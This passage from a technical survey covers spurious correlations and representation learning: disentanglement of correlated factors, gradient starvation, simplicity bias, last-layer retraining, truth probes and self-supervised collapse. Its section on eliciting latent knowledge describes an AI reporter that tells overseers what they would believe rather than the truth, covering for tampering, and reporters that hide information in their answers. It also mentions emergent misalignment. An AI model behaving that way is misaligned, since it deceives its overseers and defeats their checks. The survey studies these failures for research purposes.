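When trained with labels only, the model uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁. This helps while the correlation lasts but hurts once it is gone. Minimizing the mutual information between the coordinates is far worse. To make them independent, the model has to subtract a large part of x₂ from its estimate of s₁, so it loses accuracy even on data like the training data.

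No encoder could avoid this loss, because if one coordinate determined s₁ and the other determined s₂, the coordinates would share at least as much information as the factors do. Funke and colleagues prove that if the factors share any information, forcing the coordinates to share none makes at least one coordinate lose information about its factor. The result also holds when each factor has a group of coordinates, called a subspace, instead of a single coordinate.

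Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculate how strongly each coordinate can correlate with its own factor after a linear change to an existing representation. For height and foot length without noise, their formulas give a correlation of 1 when the coordinates may be correlated with each other and about 0.89 when they must not be. Requiring each coordinate to be uncorrelated with the other factor lowers the figure to 0.6, because removing everything correlated with foot length also removes much of the information about height. The same ordering appeared when they transformed the representations of three large image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT, to match labels for 20 kinds of animal.

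### Conditioning on the correlated attributes

The third objective in the comparison above uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much two variables reveal about each other among cases that share the value of a third. Funke and colleagues require

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

The correct representation of height and foot length meets both conditions. Among people of the same height, the height coordinate is constant, so it gives no information about the foot-length coordinate. The sum and difference of height and foot length fail because, at a fixed height, one rises with foot length and the other falls, so each determines the other.

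This works because an outside cause, such as age, makes the factors dependent, while properly separated coordinates depend on each other only through the factors. Holding either factor fixed therefore makes the coordinates independent. Almudévar and Ortega's definition of disentanglement relies on the same idea.

Neural networks need an approximate version. For each value of an attribute, Funke and colleagues take the examples in a training batch that share it and shuffle the subspaces for the other attributes among them. A second network learns to tell shuffled representations from real ones, while the encoder learns to prevent this. They tested the method on photographs of celebrities, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary classifier failed on 49 per cent of the rare non-smiling men, and the conditional method failed on 25 per cent.

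The method requires labels, attributes with discrete values, and a decision about which correlations the model should ignore. Hu and Chen (2026) point out in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* that the labels may also be too coarse. Suppose that motion sensors record several people and that the label "walking" covers both strolls and brisk walks. If one person mostly strolls and another mostly walks briskly, the kind of walk still depends on the person among recordings labeled "walking". Conditioning on the label then forces the representation to lose information about either the person or the kind of walk. The kind of walk matters for the task because a brisk walk is easy to confuse with a run.

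Hu and Chen built a version of this problem from coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and colour was correlated with both the answer and the individual digits. When the test data reversed the correlations, the method of Funke and colleagues scored 58.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for a model trained on labels only. Hu and Chen's method groups the representations under each label into clusters, conditions on the clusters and keeps revising them. It scored 85.2 per cent, and across seven data sets it beat the best rival by 7.8 percentage points on average. But a simpler version that alternated between clustering and training did worse on the digits than one that never revised its first clusters, probably because errors in each step made the other step worse.

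### Every combination possible, but not equally likely

Without labels, there is nothing to condition on. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, weaken the requirement of independence instead. Every combination of the coordinates' values must be possible, but some may be very rare, like a cow on sand. Formally, the support S of the whole representation must be the product of the supports of its coordinates:

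S(z₁, …, z_k) = S(z₁) × … × S(z_k)

Independent coordinates always satisfy this condition, and correlated ones can too. Wang and Jordan (2021) derive the same condition from causal reasoning in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* and show why it can exclude the sum and difference. Suppose z₁ lies between 1 and 2, and z₂ between 0 and 2. If the sum is 4, both must be 2, so the difference z₁ − z₂ is 0. If the sum is 1, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the difference is 1. The possible values of the difference therefore depend on the sum, however strongly z₁ and z₂ are correlated.

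The argument works only if the factors have limited ranges. A Gaussian variable can take any value, and so can the sum and difference of two Gaussians, so the condition does not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one in the example of height and foot length.

To turn the condition into a loss, Roth and colleagues take a batch of representations and, for each pair of coordinates, form every combination of a value of the first with a value of the second. They find the distance d from each combination to the nearest pair that actually occurs in the batch, keep the largest distance, and add up the results:

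Σ_{i<j} max_{z ∈ Zᵢ × Zⱼ} min_{z′ ∈ Zᵢⱼ} d(z, z′)

Zᵢ contains the batch's values of coordinate i, and Zᵢⱼ contains the pairs of values for coordinates i and j that occur together in the batch. The largest distance from any pair in Zᵢ × Zⱼ to its nearest pair in Zᵢⱼ is the Hausdorff distance between these two sets, which gives the method its name, Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS). The method checks only pairs of coordinates because no data set of realistic size contains every combination of many factors. An encoder that gave every picture the same vector would make this loss zero, so the method combines it with a reconstruction error.

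The cows and camels example shows the strength and the limit of this loss. Let the coordinates (a, b) represent the animal and the background. If a batch contains only cows on grass, (1,1), and camels on sand, (0,0), the missing combinations (1,0) and (0,1) are each at distance 1 from the nearest real pair, so the loss is 1. Adding one cow on sand and one camel on grass reduces the loss to 0, even if the batch also contains thousands of cows on grass and camels on sand.

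But if those combinations never occur, the correct representation keeps its loss of 1, while the degenerate representation (a, 0) has a loss of 0. A decoder can still rebuild every training picture from (a, 0), because the animal determines the background, so the method favours the merged feature. Some combinations are missing from the world as well as the data. Wang and Jordan give the example of rabbits, which do not appear in the sea, and count "rabbit" and "sea" as features that are not disentangled.

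Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models, many on correlated data, and scored them on uncorrelated data. The score runs up to 100 and is high when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. On Shapes3D, adding the support loss to a β-VAE raised the median score as follows:

- from 70.7 to 91.2 with no correlation;
- from 71.6 to 80.9 with one correlated pair;
- from 37.1 to 47.9 with three correlated pairs;
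- from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others.

The method helps, but strong correlations still greatly reduce performance. Scores on the other data sets stayed low; with one correlated pair of factors on dSprites, for example, the score rose from 9.5 to 19.7.

It is also unclear why the method helps as much as it does. The tests with correlated pairs used σ = 0.1, which makes a combination from opposite ends of the two ranges about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a matching one. Such combinations practically never occur, so the training data effectively lack the support that the method assumes.

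Independent support also doesn't guarantee separated factors. The function in the proof by Locatello and colleagues mixes two factors while mapping their square onto itself, so the mixed coordinates have full support too. Wang and Jordan prove that independent support can determine the factors, but only under strong additional assumptions about how any two candidate representations are related. They revised the theorem after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) strengthens the theoretical case for the condition by extending linear ICA to dependent factors.

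### Other substitutes for independence

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses sudden jumps in the density of the data to recover factors coarsely, even if they are correlated and some combinations are missing. Suppose that people just above a certain height are much more common than people just below it, whatever their foot length. On a plot of height against foot length, the jump forms a straight line parallel to an axis. As *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) explains, a smooth invertible map can bend this line but cannot erase it. An encoder that straightens all such lines and aligns them with its coordinates recovers which interval between jumps each factor lies in, but not the factor's exact value.

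The resulting method, Cliff, scored 80.3 on Shapes3D, against 70.6 for HFS and 69.7 for a β-VAE. That test measured general performance rather than resistance to correlation. Barin Pacela and colleagues also chose the best seeds using a score that requires the true factors, so nobody could choose seeds this way in ordinary use.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that rewards representations whose parts can be recombined into valid images and does not penalize correlation. Its average disentanglement score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. Each setting had only three seeds, and scores differed widely between them, so the drop could be due to chance.

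In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) distinguish factors, rather than by their distribution, by how each one acts on the observed variables, which stays the same when the factors become correlated. They prove that several criteria of this kind, including some based on sparsity, identify groups of factors even when the mixing is nonlinear. This identifiability is blockwise, so factors within the same group may still be mixed.

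## When two features predict the label equally well, which one does a network learn?

When two features both predict every training label, the loss does not determine which one a network learns, so the outcome depends on training. Almost all networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in small steps, in proportion to how quickly changing it lowers the loss. The network therefore first learns the feature that lowers the loss more quickly, which leaves little error for the other to correct.

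### Gradient starvation

The effect appears even in logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per feature. Suppose the label y is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and each picture has two features, x₁ = y for the background and x₂ = 0.1y for the animal. Both predict the label perfectly, but the second is a tenth the size of the first, as it might be if the animal filled only a small part of the picture.

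The loss for one picture is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = w₁ + 0.1w₂. This margin, m, is large when the classifier is both correct and confident. Training from w₁ = w₂ = 0 goes as follows:

1. A small increase in m lowers the loss at the rate g = 1/(1 + e^m), so g measures how much error is left to correct.
2. Gradient descent increases w₁ at the rate g and w₂ at the rate 0.1g.
3. Both weights start at zero, so w₁ is always ten times w₂.
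4. Their contributions to the margin are w₁ and 0.1w₂, a ratio of 100 to 1.
5. As the margin grows, g approaches zero and both weights almost stop growing.

Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For small steps, m + e^m = 1 + 1.01t, which gives these values:

| t | Remaining error, g | Contribution of strong feature | Contribution of weak feature | Weak feature trained alone |
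|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.53 | 0.045 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 6.84 | 0.068 | 2.18 |

Trained alone, the weak feature would eventually give a confident classifier. When it is trained alongside the strong feature, its contribution at t = 1,000 is 32 times smaller than it would be alone. The strong feature contributes 100 times as much as the weak one, and longer training does not change that ratio.

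*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature then slows the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a general definition for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i and zⱼ* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

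dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

which means that making i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to j. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker if the same examples contain some of both.

They also trained a small network on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and neither longer training nor standard changes to the optimizer and architecture made it use the vertical one.

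Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the response to the strong feature from growing so large that almost no error remains. The method needs examples in which the proportions of the two features vary. In the logistic example, every picture contains them in the same proportion, so every gradient points in the same direction and the ratio would stay at 100 to 1.

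On coloured handwritten digits, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The colour agreed with the label 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, and colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the test is not a pure case of starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the method on the test data, which nobody could do in ordinary use. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the rare blond men rose from 40 to 83 per cent, with four settings to tune. The researchers add that starvation can be useful, because a network that learns only the strongest features may overfit less.

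### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be quick to learn because it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs when it uses only that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive values belong to one class and negative values to the other. A three-slab feature needs two, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides.

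They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-slab feature and random noise, comes to rely almost entirely on the linear feature. Its weights on the three-slab feature hardly move from their starting values. One reason is that if the three-slab feature is 0 for one class and −1 or 1 equally often for the other, the product of feature and label averages zero, so the examples push the weight in opposite directions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) gives a similar explanation of the proof, in which the gradients for the simple feature keep increasing while those for the complex one fluctuate.

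To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its connection with the label. They obtained these results:

- With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, shuffling all 249 complex features had no effect on how well the network ranked the two classes. Shuffling the simple one reduced the ranking to chance. Without the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones perfectly.
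- In another test, each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy from the digit alone. One of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had no digits to use.
- When the simple feature could predict only 95 per cent of the labels and each complex feature could predict all of them, the networks still relied on the simple one. They scored 94 to 95 per cent on test data but 98 to almost 100 per cent on training data, which suggests that they had memorized many of the exceptions.

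The last result is the most serious because the networks performed worse than they could have even on data like the training data. Searching over four training settings did not prevent this. However, all these data sets were artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on artificial data to the lack of a rigorous general definition of a feature, and provides one for networks with one hidden layer.

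### How predictive and how available a feature is

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, using labels that two of these properties each predicted perfectly. They then used a separate linear classifier to identify each property from the networks' internal activations. It identified colour more accurately than shape when those two properties predicted the label, and shape more accurately than texture when those two did.

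The same order of colour, shape and texture appeared in networks with random weights, before any training. Training could even make the less favoured feature harder to read. When colour and shape both predicted every label, shape was less readable in some layers of the trained network than in an untrained one.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They generated two features, placed each along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and multiplied one by a larger number to make it more available. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier.

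When both features predicted 90 per cent of the labels, networks relied more on the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. This bias increased with the number of layers. In pictures of a circle and a square, networks also relied more on the larger shape. With photographs of birds on land or water, making the background smaller or removing its colour helped networks classify birds on the wrong background.

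Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, unlike in the logistic example. There, each feature predicted the label perfectly, so the error could shrink towards zero before the weak feature's weight had grown. If each feature is right only 90 per cent of the time, some error always remains and the loss has a single minimum. Making one feature ten times stronger then only makes its best weight ten times smaller, so after enough training the two features can contribute equally.

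For a wide two-layer network with standard nonlinear units (ReLUs), Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a feature's availability and μ is how far its average in each class lies from zero, in units of its spread. By their conversion, μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. The less predictive feature would therefore dominate once it was about 1.24 times as available. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size.

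### Frequency, compression and the choice of optimizer

Features that are easy to extract may also be common, which makes it hard to tell what drives the order of learning. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics. It then suggests that networks may instead learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in our data happen to be simple.

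At the start of logistic regression, a feature's weight grows at a rate that depends on the feature's strength and how often it agrees with the label. Suppose a shortcut of strength s agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples, while the intended feature has strength c and always agrees. From zero weights, the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to s(2α − 1) and the intended feature's in proportion to c, so the shortcut's grows faster when s(2α − 1) > c. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for the early training of a network. With α = 0.95, the shortcut's weight grows faster if the shortcut is more than about 11 per cent stronger than the intended feature. But the shortcut cannot correct the errors on the remaining 5 per cent of examples, so the network can still learn the intended feature later.

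Which feature a network learns may depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule plus a list of its errors. If a shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, recording its errors takes about 0.081 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe then gives a shorter total description only with more than about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut is always right, the complex rule never gives a shorter description, however much data there is. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicts. Under the theory, more data can also lead a network to learn a complex but unreliable cue.

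Simplicity bias may have causes other than gradient descent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* cites experiments in which other optimizers also found simple solutions. One explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so almost any search is likely to end in a simple one.

The optimizer can change the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified model of the optimizer Muon. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, then adds weaker ones one by one. Spectral gradient descent learns all of them at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first. According to the paper, this may not be an advantage, because learning simple patterns first often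 helps a network learn harder ones.

### Retraining the last layer

A network may represent a feature without using it in its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird had the expected background. Its accuracy was 38.4 per cent on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst accuracy was 94 per cent. The network could recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

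Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the whole network except its last layer. It then trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group. The results in per cent were:

| Data set | Label and correlated property | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird and background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | Hair colour and sex | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
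| MultiNLI | Contradiction and negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity and mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The average falls because the shortcut really does help on common examples.

All these networks had already been trained on other large data sets, so they may have learned the neglected features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained new networks on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit on top as the shortcut. When the lower half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could use it accurately even if the shortcut had been perfect in training. When the lower half showed a car or truck, this worked well only if the shortcut did not match the label in at least 1 per cent of the training pictures. Networks therefore often learn the neglected feature, but a perfect shortcut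 can prevent them from learning it well if it is much harder than the shortcut.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returned to the images of digits above cars and trucks. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds, with a constraint intended to make them learn more features. Information about the cars and trucks was much easier to extract from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round networks. Training a new last layer can therefore recover only part of what a network could have learned.

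In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data is not balanced across groups. They found no improvement when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set. Some methods that seem to need no group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them weights each held-out example by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct answer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. In Waterbirds, these low-p examples are often birds on the wrong background.

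*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers often work better than the last one for data unlike the training data. It suggests that one reason is neural collapse, in which a network's final representations of the examples in a class move towards their average. But Hill and colleagues found no such collapse within the usual training time on the four data sets in the table.

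### Training predictors to disagree

Balanced retraining uses labelled examples that break the correlation. If there are none, unlabelled pictures that break it can still reveal the alternative features. Lee and colleagues, who supplied the example of cows and camels, use such pictures in a method called DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"). It trains a shared network with several output heads, each of which must predict the training labels, and minimizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures. A further penalty keeps each head's proportion of "cow" predictions close to a chosen value, so that no head always gives the same answer.

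With two heads and equal numbers of unlabelled pictures in all four cells, the possible rules give these values:

| Rules used by the two heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| "a" and "b" | 0 bits |
| "a and b" and "a or b" | 0.12 bits |
| "a" or "b" with either of the other two | 0.31 bits |
| The same rule twice | 0.81 or 1 bit |

Training should therefore make one head rely on the animal and the other on the background. A person then labels a picture the heads disagree on, such as a cow on sand, and keeps the head that predicted that label.

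Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on image and language data in which the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training, and found heads that did much better on the missing groups than ordinarily trained networks. The method fails if the unlabelled data follow the same pattern as the training data, because all four rules then give the same answers. Real images also contain more than two factors, so heads can disagree about something irrelevant, such as lighting. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that methods of this kind depend heavily on the mix of unlabelled data and on the network's design and earlier training. Using the second-best network instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and adding more heads did not solve the problem.

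Training models to differ does not always produce useful differences. Yunis tested several ways to make a group of language models differ from one another, using models trained from different random starts as the baseline. None of the methods clearly improved predictions on data unlike the training data.

### Removing or naming a concept

If engineers know which feature they do not want, they can block it during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, do this for language models that receive additional training on a narrow task. They look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts, and a person decides which directions to remove. If v is such a direction, with length 1, and h is the activation vector, the model continues its calculation with

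h′ = h − (v · h)v.

This sets the component of h along v to zero throughout the additional training, so the model cannot use that component to fit the new data. In the logistic example, removing the strong feature would let the weak one grow as in the last column of the table. The strong feature's weight would stay at zero, so the feature would have no influence when the engineers restored it after training.

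One test of concept ablation used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a general tendency to cause harm. Concept ablation reduced the harmful answers by a factor of ten without making the model worse at the training task.

The method depends on finding a direction for the unwanted concept and recognizing what it means. It also works less well if that direction overlaps with the direction of a useful concept. If the cosine between the two is 0.8, removing the first leaves only 60 per cent of the length of the second. If the model also represents the unwanted concept somewhere else, it can learn to use that copy instead.

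Engineers can also name the kind of thing they want the model to classify. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that the same pictures and labels could define either a bird task or a background task, so they give the model the word "bird". A second model, trained on images and text, shows which parts of a picture match that word. The method divides the representation into relevant and irrelevant coordinates and classifies using only the relevant ones. The word can help separate a bird from its background, but it cannot indicate which of two properties of the bird itself, such as its beak or its colour, the model should use.

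### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these cases, somebody knows the right answer for a cow on sand or can name the unwanted feature. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which people may be unable to do either. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

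The engineers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers, but only for situations that they fully understand. Two very different reporters fit these answers:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, and reports that.
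- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that.

Truth and human belief always agree in the training cases, like the animal and the background, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When tampering is invisible, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

Errors in the labels make the problem worse. The one exception in a hundred favoured the animal rule because cows on sand were labelled correctly. But if people answer one question in a hundred wrongly, the translator's answers differ from 1 per cent of the labels, while the simulator's match them all. Training several reporters to give different answers might produce both kinds, but to choose between them, someone would need to know the truth in a case where the video is misleading.

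It is also unclear which reporter is simpler. The translator must connect the predictor's concepts with human ones, while the simulator must reproduce human reasoning about a video. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, received 197 proposals for solving it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and a way in which each could fail:

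- Reward a reporter whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the video.
- Require similar internal states to give similar answers. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.
- Penalize a reporter for using many of the predictor's internal values. Predicting what a person will believe may take fewer values than finding out what is true.
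- Reward answers that help a second AI system with another task. The reporter could hide useful information in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

These failures are possible but have not been observed. The organization is looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if there is one plausible counterexample.

### Truth probes

Another approach avoids human answers altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a language model's activations from its logical properties. Their method, contrast-consistent search, makes two copies of each question, one followed by "yes" and one by "no". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, gives each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The loss is

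(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting ½ every time. Across six models and ten data sets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Properties other than truth can also make this loss zero. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe detects mentions of animals, not truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

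They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to each prompt, probes often learned to detect which word had been added instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned to detect her opinion. The probes found whichever feature was most prominent, and those in the Alice experiment were close to human simulators. Other unsupervised methods had similar problems.

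Labels help a network learn the intended feature, but the training data has to include examples where the two features disagree. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains why probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" often fail on negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". It identifies two directions in the activations of several language models. One separates true from false statements of both kinds, while the other also separates them but swaps the true and false sides when the statement is negated. In training data without negations, the two features always agree, so a probe can use either or a mixture of both. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe tell the features apart, and the resulting detector reached 94 per cent accuracy. Adding common misconceptions to the training data could similarly help to separate truth from popular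 belief, because experts can label them correctly, but questions that experts also get wrong would still have misleading labels.

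## How do self-supervised models and autoencoders collapse?

A classifier has to keep enough information to predict its labels, but a self-supervised model has no labels. It usually learns by comparing two views of the same example, such as two crops of a photograph or two moments in a video. A loss based on this comparison can reward the model for discarding information. In the worst case the model discards everything, but it can also drop only a few dimensions or one of several factors, which is harder to notice.

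### Constant output

A JEPA that outputs a constant has zero prediction error, while a useful encoder usually has some error because one view rarely determines the other completely.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, worked out when training moves towards a constant output in a linear model. In the smallest case, each view is a single number with variance 1, and the two views x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8. The encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p, so the loss is ½E(pwx₁ − wx₂)². Collapse means w = 0. What happens to w depends on how gradient descent treats the target, wx₂:

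- If it adjusts w on both sides of the subtraction, the loss is w² times a fixed amount, so shrinking w always lowers it. With p = 0.5, w shrinks at the rate 0.45w.
- If it treats the target as a constant during each step, which engineers call a stop-gradient, w changes at the rate p(0.8 − p)w. With p = 0.5 it grows at the rate 0.15w, but with p = 1 it shrinks at the rate 0.2w.

A stop-gradient therefore prevents collapse only with a suitable predictor. In larger models, each direction in the data has its own ratio of growth to shrinkage (0.8/p in the example), and a direction escapes collapse if its ratio is above 1. Many JEPAs compute the target with a slowly updated average of past encoders, which changes how fast a direction escapes but not whether it does. Experiments with more than 800 models of tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary between collapse and escape. The analysis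 covers only the start of training, while the weights are still small.

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR exclude constant output through the loss itself. They compare two views of the same image, called a positive pair, with views of other images, called negatives. For representations of length 1, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ].

Here s⁺ is the dot product of the positive pair, sᵢ⁻ is the dot product with negative i, and τ is the temperature. A lower temperature gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor. If the output is constant, every dot product is 1, and with 255 negatives the loss is log 256, or about 5.5. If the positive pair has a dot product of 1 and every negative has 0, the loss at τ = 0.1 is about 0.01.

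*VICReg* (2021) describes a method that needs no negatives. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms, which *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes as follows:

- Invariance is the mean squared distance between the representations of the two views.
- Variance is the average over coordinates of max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. It penalizes any coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch is below 1.
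- Covariance is (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)², where d is the number of coordinates. It penalizes correlated coordinates.

Suppose that a and b are independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and that both views of an example share them. With ε = 0.0001, the terms for one view are:

| Representation | Invariance | Variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Redundant copies, (b, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
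| Separated, (a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss excludes constant output and exact copies, but it has the same value for separated and mixed factors.

### Lost dimensions

Negatives keep a model's output from being constant, but they do not make the model use all its output dimensions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR with 128-dimensional output vectors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that the vectors had almost no variance in some directions, and they identified two causes.

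The first is augmentation, the random changes such as cropping and recolouring that produce the two views. In a network with one linear layer and weight matrix W, training follows

dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ_data − Σ_augmentation.

The two matrices measure how much the inputs vary from one example to another and how much augmentation varies them. Both give more weight to the pairs that contribute most to the loss. Suppose each input has one coordinate for shape and one for colour. The data have variance 1 in both, while augmentation adds variance 0.2 to shape and 1.5 to colour. X then has 0.8 and −0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If X stays fixed, as the theorem assumes, the weights on shape grow by a factor of 55 by time 5, and the weights on colour shrink to 8 per cent of their starting values. The network loses colour because colour varies more between two views of one example than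 between examples.

Engineers often want this, since they choose augmentations to remove nuisance factors. But a model that ignores colour cannot later tell ripe fruit from unripe.

The second cause operates even when augmentation is weak, if the network has more than one layer. In a two-layer network, a signal in a given direction passes through one weight in each layer. If both weights equal σ, they grow at the rate kσ³, where k is the amount by which the data's variance in that direction exceeds the augmentation's. With a single layer the rate is kσ. If k = 1 in two directions whose weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, the two-layer network's larger weights reach 1.0 by time 12, while the smaller ones reach only 0.115. With a single layer, the ratio between them would have stayed at 2. Since k is the same in both directions, one falls behind only because of its random starting weights.

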